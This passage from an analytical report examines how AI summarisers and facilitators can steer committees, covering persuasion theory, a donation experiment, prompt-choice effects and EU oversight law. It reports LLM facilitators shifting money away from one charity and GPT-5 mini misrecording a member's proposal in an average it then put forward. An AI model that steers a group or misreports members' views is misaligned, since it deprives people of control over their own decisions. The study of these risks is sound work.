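A fully informed board would approve only 33 per cent of candidates. Requiring a unanimous vote removes the extra influence the operator gains by sending members separate messages, but the operator still has as much influence as the prosecutor had over a single judge. Unanimity cannot reduce that influence further in this case because the members share the same interests, so a message that convinces one member would also convince the others.

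### Turning a large electorate around

In *Social Media and Democracy*, Gradwohl, Heller and Hillman (2022) show that someone who controls a personalised source of information can reverse Condorcet's conclusion that more voters make the majority more reliable.

Suppose that either policy A or policy B is better for everyone, and that each voter's own information is right 55 per cent of the time. A social media platform wants A to win whichever policy is better. If A is better, the platform sends everyone the message "A is better". If B is better, the platform sends each voter that same message with 70 per cent probability, and "B is better" otherwise. Some messages are false, but the voters know the rule and allow for it.

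A voter who receives "A is better" should now put the chance that this is true at 64 per cent if her own information agrees and 54 per cent if it does not, so she votes for A either way. When B is better, about 70 per cent of a large electorate therefore vote for A, and the majority is almost always wrong. A voter deciding alone would be right 30 per cent of the time in that case, so adding voters makes the decision worse, even though each of them makes the best use of the information she has.

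Checking whether the messages lean towards A, the platform's favourite, may not reveal the manipulation. Gradwohl and colleagues describe another rule, under which the platform sends "B is better" to 47 per cent of voters when A is better and to 57 per cent when B is. False messages then favour B slightly more often than A. But "B is better" is too weak to change the vote of someone whose own information favours A, while the rarer "A is better" is just strong enough to change the vote of someone whose own information favours B. Only voters whose own information and message both favour B vote for it. They make up 21 per cent of the electorate when A is better and 31 per cent when B is, so A always wins.

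Better-informed voters are harder to steer. If their own information is right more than about 71 per cent of the time, no rule of this kind can guarantee that A wins. The limit rises to 75 per cent if the platform also knows which way each voter leans and can adapt its messages. This gives committees a reason to let members examine some of the evidence directly, since people who know a subject only through the operator have no other information to compare with what the operator tells them.

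### AI facilitators and real donations

The theory describes someone who steers on purpose. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) studied how AI facilitators affected decisions when nobody had told them to favour an outcome. In two studies, 879 participants (846 people, some of whom took part twice) worked in groups of three to help divide $7,200 of real money among nine charities. Each group held three five-minute discussions, each about three of the charities. Members wrote down how they would divide the money before and after each discussion. The researchers set the donations by combining the final answers, giving more weight to groups whose members agreed.

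The first study compared Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 mini (all 2025) as facilitators. The second, with 225 groups, compared discussions without AI to discussions with Gemini under two prompts. One prompt instructed Gemini to summarise, and the other instructed it to step in when it detected a problem, such as one person dominating or the group agreeing without giving reasons. Both prompts described Gemini as neutral and gave it no preferred charity.

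The AI did not reliably bring members closer to agreement than discussion without it. On a scale from 0 to 100, agreement rose by an average of 28.9 points during discussions without AI, 31.8 with the summarising facilitator and 26.4 with the other. The differences were small enough to be due to chance, and most groups already agreed well without help.

The AI did change where some of the money went. Participants gave the Global Fund for Women 3.8 percentage points less after discussions with the summarising facilitator than after discussions without AI, and 5.5 points less after discussions with the problem-spotting facilitator. An equal share would have been 33 per cent, so the larger drop was about a sixth of an equal share. In the first study, discussions with Gemini favoured an animal welfare charity, but this finding is less certain because that study had no discussions without AI for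 comparison.

The researchers had planned their tests of agreement and of which discussions people preferred, but their analyses of steering and of how people talked were exploratory, and they had not chosen the number of participants with these in mind. With nine charities and two prompts, they had 18 chances to find a shift, and about one would pass the usual 5 per cent threshold by luck. The results for the Global Fund for Women passed a threshold of 0.1 per cent, so this kind of luck is unlikely to explain them. But group members who have just agreed on a split give nearly identical answers, and counting a group's three members separately would make the evidence look stronger than it is. Another experiment should test the result for this charity, with the prediction written down beforehand.

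Parisi and colleagues suggest that the facilitators steered groups by repeating people's proposals, which made unusual ones seem more legitimate. In one transcript, a participant proposed giving everything to two animal charities and nothing to orphans, and added that this could "definitely change". Gemini restated the split, asked whether everyone was comfortable with it and then asked each remaining member to confirm. The group settled on it within two minutes. But Gemini had also invited arguments for giving to the orphans, and another member had offered to accept the split before Gemini proposed it.

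Repetition cannot be the whole explanation. It could move money towards any charity that was the subject of an unusual proposal, but it doesn't explain why the Global Fund for Women lost funding under both prompts. The charity also lost more with the facilitator that mainly asked questions than with the one that summarised.

Other transcripts show more direct influence. GPT-5 mini offered one group three ready-made splits, and two members adopted one of them at some point. It then averaged the members' proposals, but it entered 40 per cent for the rainforest charity for a member who had twice said 20. The average therefore gave that charity 21 per cent instead of 14, and time ran out four seconds after GPT-5 mini proposed it.

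### What the participants noticed

In the second study, participants tended to prefer the discussions with AI. Many who did cited inclusion, saying for example that the facilitator "made sure everyone was heard". But the transcripts show no improvement in inclusion. Members' message counts were about as unequal with AI as without it, and groups wrote an average of 14 messages with AI and 15 without. Parisi and colleagues call this an "illusion of inclusion".

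The illusion may be weaker than the name suggests. After every discussion, participants also rated how much they had felt heard and understood, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 4.5 without AI and 4.4 with either facilitator. The comments about inclusion came from people explaining why they liked the AI, and most participants may not have felt the same. Counting messages also has limits, because a quiet member can feel included when a facilitator takes up her one remark.

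The paper also states that participants trusted the process more when the AI steered them, but its surveys contain no question about trust. Participants rated their satisfaction and how well the group had worked together no higher with AI than without it. The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that many people preferred facilitators that were also shifting their decisions. That is still a reason not to treat participants' approval as proof that a facilitator is neutral.

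### How far the theory applies to committees

The most obvious objection is that the models give the operator knowledge she would rarely have. In the tram example, she must know what the stop is worth to each councillor. If it were worth 0.9 instead of 1.1, ruling out one ward would leave the other two councillors expecting a loss of 0.05, and the line would be voted down. Her best strategy usually leaves the people she persuades only just willing to agree, so a small misjudgement can ruin it.

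But an operator can often accept a lower success rate in return for a safety margin. If the prosecutor's tests pointed to guilt for 20 innocent defendants instead of 30, the judge would convict 50 per cent of defendants, each with a 60 per cent chance of being guilty. Councillors' interests are also easier to guess than most people's, since their wards, parties and past votes are public.

A stronger objection is that real committees have other sources. In the tram example, after the operator rules out ward C, anyone who learns which of the other two wards will get the stop can defeat her plan by turning the losing ward's councillor against the line. Councillors A and B have little reason to ask, because voting now is worth 0.05 to each of them, while if the full truth came out, the line would be rejected and they would get nothing. Councillor C has a strong reason to find out, so the group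 is safer if its outvoted members can investigate and report to the others before the vote. This protection is weaker when all the members' sources rely on the same AI summary.

The theory assumes that voters know the rule behind each message and draw the right conclusion from it, including from what the operator left out. Councillors who have never seen the prompt cannot do this. They may take a one-sided selection of true statements for a fair sample, which would let an operator steer them further than is possible in the models. Or they might become suspicious and discount everything, and so lose the benefit of the accurate parts.

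A defender can fairly say that the steering in the experiment was small and apparently unintended. The Global Fund for Women still received 838 dollars, just over a ninth of the money. Influence over a group can also help it reach the right answer, as it did in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*.

However, a yes-or-no vote can magnify a small shift. If each of nine independent members has a 50 per cent chance of voting yes, a proposal passes half the time. If something lowers each member's chance by 5.5 percentage points, it passes only about 37 per cent of the time. Parisi and colleagues did not test votes of this kind, so the calculation shows only how such an effect could grow. Steering can undermine the third premise even when it is unintentional, because that premise is about whether the group decides, not what the operator wanted.

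The groups in the experiment also could not notice the shift. Each discussed a given set of charities only once, with or without a facilitator, so it could not know what it would have decided otherwise. The researchers saw the pattern only by comparing many groups. A council that votes once on its high street has no such comparison unless someone reruns the preparation with different settings.

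## Who sets the agents' parameters

An operator can steer a group without lying or even meaning to, so it matters which settings can influence the group and who chooses them. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites the researcher Palomo Hernández, who argues that a system's training data, optimisation target and method of combining opinions all express a view of what deliberation is for. More ordinary settings, such as a page limit, can also express such a view.

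### Nine choices and what they can change

Before an AI can summarise the 2,000 letters about the high street or join the council's discussion, someone has to make at least nine choices:

- The model. In the study of European Parliament debates, GPT-5 represented speakers from the middle of a debate much better than Claude Sonnet 4 did. If the best objection to the closure is in letter 1,000, the choice of model may determine whether councillors read it.
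- The prompt. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) describes an experiment in which 2,004 people saw mock search pages on debated health topics. Some pages had an AI summary that stressed benefits, some had one that stressed harms and some had none. The summaries influenced people's attitudes. A prompt that asks for "benefits of the closure" could do the same to councillors.
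- The sources. Suppose 1,100 letters oppose the closure and 900 support it, but 300 of the opponents live outside the town. If the AI reads only residents' letters, supporters lead by 900 to 800.
- The number and names of themes. Suppose 30 per cent of letters mention safety, and three separate groups of 12 per cent mention parking, deliveries and buses. Safety tops the list, unless someone merges the other three into "access", which then leads with 36 per cent. Such merging is routine. In *Human-AI Narrative Synthesis to Foster Shared Understanding in Civic Decision-Making* (2025), researchers cut 1,048 themes that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o (both 2024) had found in residents' stories to 190.
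- The treatment of rare views. The forty letters about the doctor make up 2 per cent of the total. A rule that reports only themes above 3 per cent would leave them out.
- The length. A one-page summary may have room to report that shopkeepers could accept the closure, but not their condition that it must start after the morning deliveries.
- When an agent speaks. Beacock and Saltz (2025), in *Facilitation in the AI Era*, report from a study of 22 professional facilitators that some step in to stop a group from deciding too quickly. An agent that sums up as soon as most members agree would do the opposite, and might end the discussion before anyone mentions ambulances.
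- What an agent relays. Facilitators also told Beacock and Saltz that groups often reach agreement because people let go of earlier concerns. A relay agent that repeats every old objection could prevent this. One that relays only the latest points could bury a worry about ambulances that nobody had answered.
- What counts as consensus. The Habermas Machine looks for statements that people will rank highly, but *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out that its prompt could ask for areas of disagreement instead. If councillors read that residents want a livelier high street, they may approve the closure. If they read that residents are evenly split on it, they may order a trial first.

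On the last of these choices, *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) warns that high rankings cannot show whether participants reasoned their way to common ground or the model merely produced wording that nobody minded.

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how much the choice of model and prompt can change a conclusion. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science studies with 18 language models, producing 13 million labels. They used these labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones, and compared the results with those from reference labels.

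Someone who wanted a particular answer could usually get it by trying different models and rewording the prompt a few times. Some combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant difference between two groups in 94 per cent of cases where there was no real difference, and reversed the direction of a real difference in 68 per cent of cases where there was one. Even researchers with no preferred answer would have reached a wrong conclusion in about 31 per cent of cases with the best models tested, and in half with the small ones.

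Yet the wording of the prompt explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in these errors. No style of prompt was reliably safer than another, so careful wording does little to prevent accidental errors. An operator who tries many prompts can still choose one that errs in the direction they want.

The danger is greatest when the result is close. Error rates approached 70 per cent for differences near the threshold of statistical significance and fell as the real differences grew. No reasonable prompt would have reversed the result of the New Zealand consultation, where nearly every submission with a clear position opposed the bill. A prompt could much more easily reverse the result for a council whose letters split 1,050 to 950.

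### Four ways to read 63 documents

If one method of preparing evidence were simply the best, an expert could choose it, and who decides would matter less. *AI archetypes for policy analysis* (Leam, 2026) describes how Aleksei Turobov and Diane Coyle compared four methods of finding themes in the same 63 United Nations documents on AI. The two that used language models relied on OpenAI's GPT models, including a 2024 version of GPT-4.

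| Method | What it produced |
|---|---|
| Five experts read the documents | The deepest analysis, including assumptions and relationships that the texts left unstated |
| Analysts used a custom version of GPT-4 in a chat window, with a written protocol | 713 labels with quotations, which analysts grouped into 12 themes |
| A script sent each document to a GPT model with fixed instructions | 473 labels with quotations and 57 overlapping themes, later merged into 9 |
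| A statistical program looked for words that tend to occur together | 14 rough topics without quotations |

Turobov and Coyle found no technical criterion for choosing among the four methods, because each balances speed, cost, depth and oversight differently. Even in the scripted method, which looked the most automatic, people had to decide how to reduce 57 themes to nine. Turobov and Coyle argue that whoever writes the criteria for merging themes decides which themes exist. They therefore treat the written protocol as a governance document and recommend that a department's accountable officer sign off on the method.

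All four methods found the same core subjects, such as human rights and security, so the choice among them may matter little to a minister who only needs an overview. An operator can also rule out bad options by measuring how often a model mislabels a letter or invents a quotation. But no technical test can show whether nine themes are better than twelve, because that depends on what the reader needs to decide.

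### Six candidates for operator

Vendors often become operators by default, because their systems come with settings already in place. Unanimous AI, for example, designed the matching engine that selects which arguments reach each Hyperchat room. The argument for leaving vendors in control is that they know best how the system behaves, other people cannot foresee what a change will do, and a vendor would lose customers over bad results. The last premise is the weakest, since customers seldom discover what a summary left out. *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* (Weinberg, 2026) describes public bodies that lack technical staff, write loose specifications, and routinely waive their audit rights or use them poorly. A vendor also profits if its customers find it hard to leave. And a company like Unanimous AI, however well it knows its software, does not know which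 argument matters most to a particular town.

One argument for letting the sponsoring institution choose the settings is that it has to answer for the evidence. This assumes that those who answer for something should control it, and that voters or a parliament can hold the institution to account. But the institution often wants a particular answer, and the operator in the tram example needed only one true statement to win a vote she would otherwise have lost. New Zealand's Ministry for Regulation put a bill out for consultation and also wrote the rules for classifying responses as support or opposition. The result was lopsided and nothing about it suggests that the ministry slanted the count, but if it had been close, opponents would have had reason to ask whether the ministry had done so. Officials usually know the policy well, but few departments have staff who can test a language model.

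Professional facilitators have the most relevant skill for some of the settings, such as when an agent speaks, because they are experts in designing discussions. The facilitators Beacock and Saltz interviewed agreed that process design is most of their work. These facilitators were describing their own trade and wrote the report with Jigsaw, a technology incubator at Google, so both they and Jigsaw had an interest in concluding that developers should work with facilitators. The conclusion is still plausible. However, facilitators may be less impartial about a discussion's outcome than is supposed, because the sponsor usually hires them and may hire them again. Their expertise in discussion also does not enable them to predict how a model will behave. In one case, Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which organises deliberative polls, helped to develop an online platform with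 an automated moderator.

If control means that a decision follows the group's own reasons, the group has the strongest claim to set the parameters. Choosing categories involves judging what matters, so when outsiders choose them, the summary reflects the outsiders' priorities. Councillors also know things about the town that a vendor does not, such as how people get to the doctor. But a majority on the council could choose a cut-off that hides the minority's best argument, and few members could predict the effects of a prompt. Each of New Zealand's select committees can decide whether to use AI on submissions, which is a cruder form of control than deciding how to use it.

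An outside body is better suited to auditing the agents than to operating them. It could employ specialists and have no stake in the decision, but its greatest advantage is that it could compare many groups. In the experiment with charitable donations, no group could tell that its AI facilitator had shifted money away from one charity, but researchers who looked at many groups could. Independence is harder to secure. The Alan Turing Institute, for example, evaluated the Department for Transport's consultation tool after helping to build it. And if one outside body chose the same categories for every council, one bad category would mislead all of them.

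Opposing parties could also set the parameters jointly, so that nobody needs to be neutral. Each side will reject settings that hurt it, so settings that both accept are unlikely to favour either. Each side also knows its own case better than a neutral expert would. Something similar happened when patients, doctors and advocates in the United States negotiated a new algorithm for allocating donated kidneys, though the process took more than a decade. Joint control does not protect people who take no part in the negotiation. Shopkeepers and cyclists could agree on a list of categories that omits access to the doctor, because neither side depends on it. A party that prefers the status quo can also preserve it by never agreeing.

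No single candidate has all the expertise, accountability and impartiality needed to set the parameters, but a council can divide the job. Supporters and opponents of the closure could agree on the sources, the categories and the treatment of rare views, while technical staff test the settings on a sample of letters. A named official would answer for the result, and an outside body would check it. This would be too much work for routine decisions, but it is reasonable for one that will change a town for decades.

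### When the public wrote rules for a model

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, have tested what happens when members of the public set an AI's rules. The rules formed a "constitution", a written list of principles that the company uses in training to steer the model towards some answers and away from others. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, describe the procedure:

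1. The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults who resembled the population in age, gender, income and region. They excluded people who were not familiar with generative AI.
2. Participants voted on statements about how a chatbot should behave and added their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.
3. The researchers removed duplicate, offensive, irrelevant and unintelligible statements, which left 275.
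4. They ranked these by support and worked down the list until they had 95 distinct ideas.
5. They merged similar statements, reworded them as instructions and trained a model on them. They trained a second model in the same way on Anthropic's own constitution.

About half the concepts in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The model trained on the public's version showed less bias than the other model in all nine social categories of a standard test, and did about as well on language and mathematics. Both models had the design of Claude Instant 1.2 (2023), which newer models have long since replaced.

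The experiment shows that public input can change a model without making it less capable. It doesn't show that the model behaved as the public wanted, because Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of whether it followed its principles. A year later, *C3AI* (2025) noted that researchers had not yet investigated how closely such a model follows any particular principle.

The public also had limited control over its own constitution. The researchers stopped at 95 ideas because Anthropic's constitution contained 95, partly to make the two models comparable and partly to reduce the risk that training would fail.

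The measure of support was another choice. Software sorted the participants by opinion into two groups, one of 708 people and one of 386. A statement's score was the share of one group that agreed with it multiplied by the share of the other, and statements needed about 0.72 to get in. A statement backed by 99 per cent of the larger group and 70 per cent of the smaller one would have the support of about 89 per cent of all participants, but it would score 0.69 and be left out. A statement with 86 per cent support in each group would score 0.74 and get in.

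The formula lets a smaller group block a statement that most people want, so *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) is only partly right to describe the process as a kind of majority rule. Protecting minorities in this way is defensible, but the researchers, not the participants, chose to do it.

### Who prepares the choice of settings

If a group sets the parameters, somebody has to prepare the information for that choice. A briefing about prompts can slant the choice of prompt, just as a summary of letters can slant the vote on the street. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang and colleagues gave the first participants 21 example statements, seven of them taken directly from principles in Anthropic's constitution. They think it unlikely that the examples mattered much, given how many statements people eventually voted on. They may be right, but they did not test this by starting another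 group with different examples. Leaving the examples out was not a good option either, because participants in earlier trials without them were often confused and proposed statements beyond the project's scope.

The regress ends when a choice is easy enough for the group to check for itself. Councillors who cannot read 2,000 letters can still read a one-page prompt and a list of categories. They can also read fifty of the letters themselves, without AI, and compare them with the summaries that two different prompts produce. Drawing the fifty at random keeps anyone's preference from affecting the selection, and opponents of the first prompt could write the second.

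Fixing the settings before the letters arrive also prevents an operator from trying twenty prompts and keeping the most convenient summary. Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers register their settings in advance and report every combination they try, because outsiders can hardly detect such selection afterwards.

But an operator who commits to settings in advance can still slant them. In the theory of Bayesian persuasion, the prosecutor chose his tests before he knew any results and still got twice as many convictions as a perfect investigation would have produced. An operator can also often guess what the letters will say. If the letters raise something that no category covers, sticking to the original list would do harm. It is better to allow a change to the list, record it and show the council the results with and without it.

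Publishing the settings lets critics look for a slanted design. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* argues that the public can understand and debate a written constitution more easily than the many individual ratings that people otherwise use to train a model. A prompt has the same advantage. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) notes that some prominent AI developers already publish their system prompts, the standing instructions that users do not normally see. Canada's innovation department did not publish its prompts. Even with a published prompt, critics also need the letters, the model and the time to rerun the analysis to find out what the model does with it.

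A right of appeal requires less of outsiders. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* takes from several critics the principle that participants must be able to trace, contest and reshape how a system represents them. Weinberg proposes that organisers return an AI's synthesis to the participants for correction before decision-makers see it. Whoever hears an appeal only has to compare one letter with the summary, which requires no AI and so avoids the regress. But appeals work only if people notice the problem and complain, and few Habermolt users revised what their agents had written for them.

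### Publishing the settings and gaming them

Disclosing the settings also helps people exploit them. A campaign that knows the summary will report only themes in more than 3 per cent of 2,000 letters can work out that it needs 61. If it knows that software removes identical letters, its supporters can ask a chatbot to reword theirs.

The Habermas Machine has the same vulnerability because it relies on participants to give their sincere opinions. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* warns that if they misrepresent their opinions, the group statement may not reflect their real common ground. The machine's revised statements tended to give minorities extra weight, so a member of the majority could gain by posing as someone who felt left out. Keeping the system's workings secret offers only limited protection because, as the paper notes, people may learn to manipulate the result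 through repeated use even if they do not understand how the system works.

Some rules for combining estimates are harder to manipulate than others. Suppose five councillors estimate how many jobs the closure would cost, and their honest answers are 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40. The councillor who believes 40 can raise the average from 20 to 40 by reporting 140. If the council uses the median, the middle answer, the result stays at 20 however much that councillor exaggerates the losses. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) explains that members who want the result to be close to their own estimate do best under the median by reporting it honestly.

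This solution does not work for every kind of decision. According to an impossibility result described in the same work, under general conditions no rule for combining judgements on connected questions can both guarantee a coherent outcome and remove every incentive to misreport. In the earlier example, three councillors voted separately on what residents wanted and on the shops' trade, and the votes led to closing the street. Councillor B expected the shops to suffer and opposed the closure. B could have kept the street open by falsely voting no on what residents wanted, which would have changed the majority on that question.

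The harm done by gaming the system depends on who does it. *Strategic Opinion Manipulation in Multiplex Networks* (2026) models a platform that combines the opinions of people in a network, some of whom can easily exaggerate. Their exaggerations cancel out if the people with the most power to move the result hold typical opinions, but distort the result if those people hold unusual ones.

One argument against full disclosure is that publishing a prompt may help those whose gaming would do the most damage. Organised campaigns are more likely than ordinary residents to study the prompt, and their views are often less typical. But secrecy can have the same effect, because lobbyists who know the officials or take part in every consultation may work out the settings anyway, while ordinary residents do not.

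An operator could avoid much of the problem by depositing the full settings with an outside body before the consultation opens and publishing them when it closes. Residents could not then tailor their letters to the prompt, and the operator could not adjust it after seeing what they wrote. Residents would still need to know some rules in advance, such as how the operator treats identical letters, because otherwise people who sign a template in good faith might not have their views counted. Delayed publication also works less well for a council that uses the same settings every year.

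### What the law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act of 2024 addresses automation bias by name. It applies to "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, policing and migration. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely on it too much.

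Awareness is a modest safeguard, since no training in Skitka's flight experiments reduced omission errors.

Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as using facial recognition to pick someone out of a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. Separate verification matters because Cymek found signs of reduced effort in second inspectors only when they could see the first inspector's marks. In law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can do great harm, the rule does not apply if it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

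None of these duties apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI took effect six days earlier and postponed them. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, explains that they now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include biometric identification. For AI in products covered by certain EU safety laws, the date is now 2 August 2028. The preamble to the amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), cites delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up national systems for checking compliance. The amendment also weakened a duty to ensure that staff understand AI, so organisations now only have to take measures to support that understanding.

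Even in 2028, much of the AI that prepares information for committees will probably fall outside Article 14. A tool that summarises letters about a street does not clearly belong to any listed use. The original Act also exempts some systems that only do preparatory work for a listed use, if they pose no significant risk, do not materially influence the decision and do not profile individuals. Operators and their critics are likely to dispute whether a summary materially influences a decision.

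Compliance will also be hard to check. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional testing methods cannot easily establish whether oversight is effective. It adds that Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa already require human involvement in some AI-driven decisions, but in less specific terms.

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required certain systems to disclose that people are interacting with an AI, according to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL. This should cover facilitator and relay agents that chat with participants. People in a Hyperchat room in the EU would then have to be told that one of the voices was an AI, but they would not learn from this disclosure how the AI chose its arguments.

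### Standards and public ownership

Weinberg says AI-supported deliberation operates in a "near-total standards vacuum", whereas election technology has international monitoring norms. He wants bodies such as the OECD and the International Organization for Standardization to set minimum requirements for transparency, auditing, data protection and minority views. He would also disqualify any tool that independent tests show is worse than human readers at preserving rare and dissenting contributions.

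The proposed test is good because it targets losses that readers of a summary cannot see. But it requires people to analyse the same material without AI, which is expensive, and if they also miss many rare views, a tool could miss just as many and still pass. A standard could add a fixed minimum, for example by planting a few known objections among the letters and requiring the tool to report nearly all of them.

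Weinberg also calls on governments and foundations to fund open-source platforms under public control, so that a company cannot change the rules of a public debate or shut it down. Polis, the open-source voting tool that the researchers adapted for *Collective Constitutional AI*, is a partial example of such a platform. Participants in Taiwan's vTaiwan programme could watch it group their opinions as they voted. Turobov and Coyle expect governments to move towards running their own models, partly because some documents must stay on government premises.

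Public ownership would reduce dependence on vendors, but the sponsor's conflict of interest would remain or get worse. Britain's government owns Consult, for example, and its officials edit the list of themes for consultations on the government's own policies. A publicly owned platform would need managers whom the department running the consultation could not instruct or dismiss.

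## Procedures that help a group keep its judgement

A town council has little say over European law or a vendor's software, but it can decide how to run its own meetings. It can require a larger majority, which makes members harder to steer, or recruit people who think differently, which may reduce reliance on an AI. It can also change when members see the AI's output, how their votes combine with it and who checks the summary. Researchers have tested several such procedures, mostly on questions with known answers. Most of them prevent one kind of mistake but cause some of another kind.

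### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Groups that judged defendants with COMPAS's prediction in front of them often started from that prediction, before anyone had formed a view. A simple remedy is for each member to write down an answer, and the main reason for it, before seeing the AI's output. The group then reads the output, discusses it and votes.

This makes people less likely to change their minds, whether the AI is right or wrong, as it did with the puzzle teams in Milan. *Beyond AI advice* reports the same pattern for individuals. People usually kept a correct first answer when the AI contradicted them, but those whose first answer was wrong switched to the AI's correct one only 34 per cent of the time. The AI was right in about 62 per cent of these disagreements and people ended up right in about 52 per cent, so they would have done better to accept the AI's answer every time.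 Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, note a similar trade-off with interfaces that push people to think harder about AI advice.

A council might still accept losing a few points of accuracy, because catching the AI's mistakes may matter more to it, especially on a subject where nobody has tested the AI. But writing down an answer first is weak protection when all the AI advisers agree. Every participant in *More Isn't Always Better* answered first, and on the income task most of those who started out right still changed their answer when all three AI advisers disagreed with them.

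The council can also use the written answers later to count how often its members moved towards the AI's answer and, on factual questions, how often they were right to do so.

Members who judge first need evidence to base their judgement on. Councillors who know the 2,000 letters only through a summary would be writing down their prejudices, so they need to read some of the letters beforehand.

Members could also prepare their arguments before the meeting. De Jong, Jacobsen and van Berkel (2025), in *Confirmation Bias as a Cognitive Resource in LLM-Supported Deliberation*, propose that each member work out a position without AI, use a language model to phrase it well, and then rehearse for the meeting by having the model raise objections. Members who begin alone bring their own arguments for the others to attack, rather than the same ones they might all have got from a chatbot. The proposal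 is plausible, but the paper does not test it in an experiment.

Using AI to phrase members' views is also disputed. *Deliberative Muscles & AI* (Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues, 2026), a report from DemocracyNext, which promotes citizens' assemblies, argues that people do not practise giving reasons when software turns their rough thoughts into a polished argument. The report favours software that only asks questions. Some assemblies in Japan use a tool called Cartographer after members have heard an expert. It asks each person what they think and what they do not yet understand, and the members at each table look at the answers together before they start talking. Its developer, Shutaro Aoyama, admits that even this is not neutral, since the order and wording of the questions can shape the answers.

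### Combining separate judgements

Judging first still leaves members to decide when to give way to the AI, which they do badly. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, propose a rule that spares them that decision:

1. One person and an AI answer a yes-or-no question separately.
2. If they agree, their answer stands.
3. If they disagree, a second person answers independently, and that answer stands.

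Suppose each person is right 70 per cent of the time and the AI 80 per cent, and their errors are independent. When the AI is right, the rule fails only if both people would be wrong. When the AI is wrong, the rule succeeds only if both people are right, which happens 0.7 × 0.7 = 49 per cent of the time.

| | Right when AI is right | Right when AI is wrong | Right overall | People needed, on average |
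|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 70% | 70% | 70% | 1 |
| Majority of three people | 78% | 78% | 78% | 2.4 |
| AI alone | 100% | 0% | 80% | 0 |
| Hybrid confirmation tree | 91% | 49% | 83% | 1.4 |

(The majority vote needs a third person only when the first two disagree.)

Berger and colleagues applied the rule to answers that people and AI systems had already given in six datasets on skin cancer, faked videos, criminal rearrests and world events. Only one of the six systems was a language model. The rule was right 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points more often than a majority of three people, and it used 28 to 44 per cent fewer human judgements. *Beyond AI advice*, by four of the same researchers, compared the rule with showing people the AI's advice. The rule was more accurate in all ten datasets, by about 4.5 points overall.

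In the first six datasets, however, the AI alone did even better. The rule's small lead over the AI in the table depends on people and machines making independent errors, but in practice they tended to get the same cases wrong. Accuracy alone would therefore have been a reason to leave people out of the decisions.

The rule also does poorly when the AI is wrong. In those cases, across the ten datasets, the rule gave the right answer 12 percentage points less often than people who had seen the AI's advice, and 17 points less often than people without AI. This is because the rule amounts to a majority vote of two people and the AI. At least one person approves every decision, but the AI's answer decides the outcome whenever the two people would disagree. To correct more errors, a council could send each disagreement to a full discussion of the evidence instead of to one more person, though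 neither paper tested this.

Many AI systems produce a probability, so the operator also has to choose the cut-off above which it counts as a "yes". With the lowest cut-off, the AI always answers yes, and a proposal passes unless both people reject it. With the highest, the AI always answers no, and a proposal passes only if both people approve it. Doctors can lower the cut-off to miss fewer tumours if they accept more false alarms. A council would have to agree on the cut-off before it saw any cases.

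The rule's main drawback is that it needed a second person in 22 to 49 per cent of cases across the ten datasets. It also requires people who can see the original evidence. A council could use it to label letters as for or against the closure, but a person would have to read every letter, so it makes sense only for a sample or a close result.

An alternative to hiding the AI's answer is to show people its two leading answers. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a test of this on 122 low-confidence questions. People's accuracy rose by 17.4 points on the questions the model got right. On the 76 it got wrong, the change in accuracy was small enough to be due to chance, and people still adopted the model's wrong answers more often than not.

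### Second opinions from other people

Lu and colleagues tested whether a second opinion keeps people from relying too heavily on an AI. In their first experiment, 428 people decided whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative. All of them saw the verdict of an AI based on RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, and the AI was right on 15 of the reviews. Some also saw the verdict of another person who had judged the reviews without AI.

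People with a second opinion followed the AI's wrong verdicts less often, but they also rejected more of its right ones. Since three in four verdicts were right, these effects roughly cancelled out, and accuracy did not change significantly. People also took longer. A second experiment, with 516 people, had much the same result whether the second opinion was presented as coming from a person or from another AI.

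Some of these second opinions were poor. One set came from people who agreed with the AI on only 30 per cent of the reviews. Since the AI was right on 15 of the 20 reviews, these people could have been right on at most 11. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how disagreement affects people than of how good advice does.

In a third experiment, with 336 people, some participants could ask for a second opinion when they wanted one. Those who asked at least once followed fewer of the AI's wrong verdicts without rejecting more of its right ones, but only when the second opinions usually agreed with the AI. This result is promising, but it doesn't establish that the second opinions helped, because people who ask for advice may differ from those who don't.

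Later research used more AI advisers in place of the other person. In *More Isn't Always Better*, people with three AI advisers for the income task felt less ownership of the decision than people with one (3.1 against 3.9 on a scale from 0 to 6). A committee that wants a second opinion would do better to ask someone who has read the letters, because someone who has read only the same summary will have missed the same things.

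### Organised dissent

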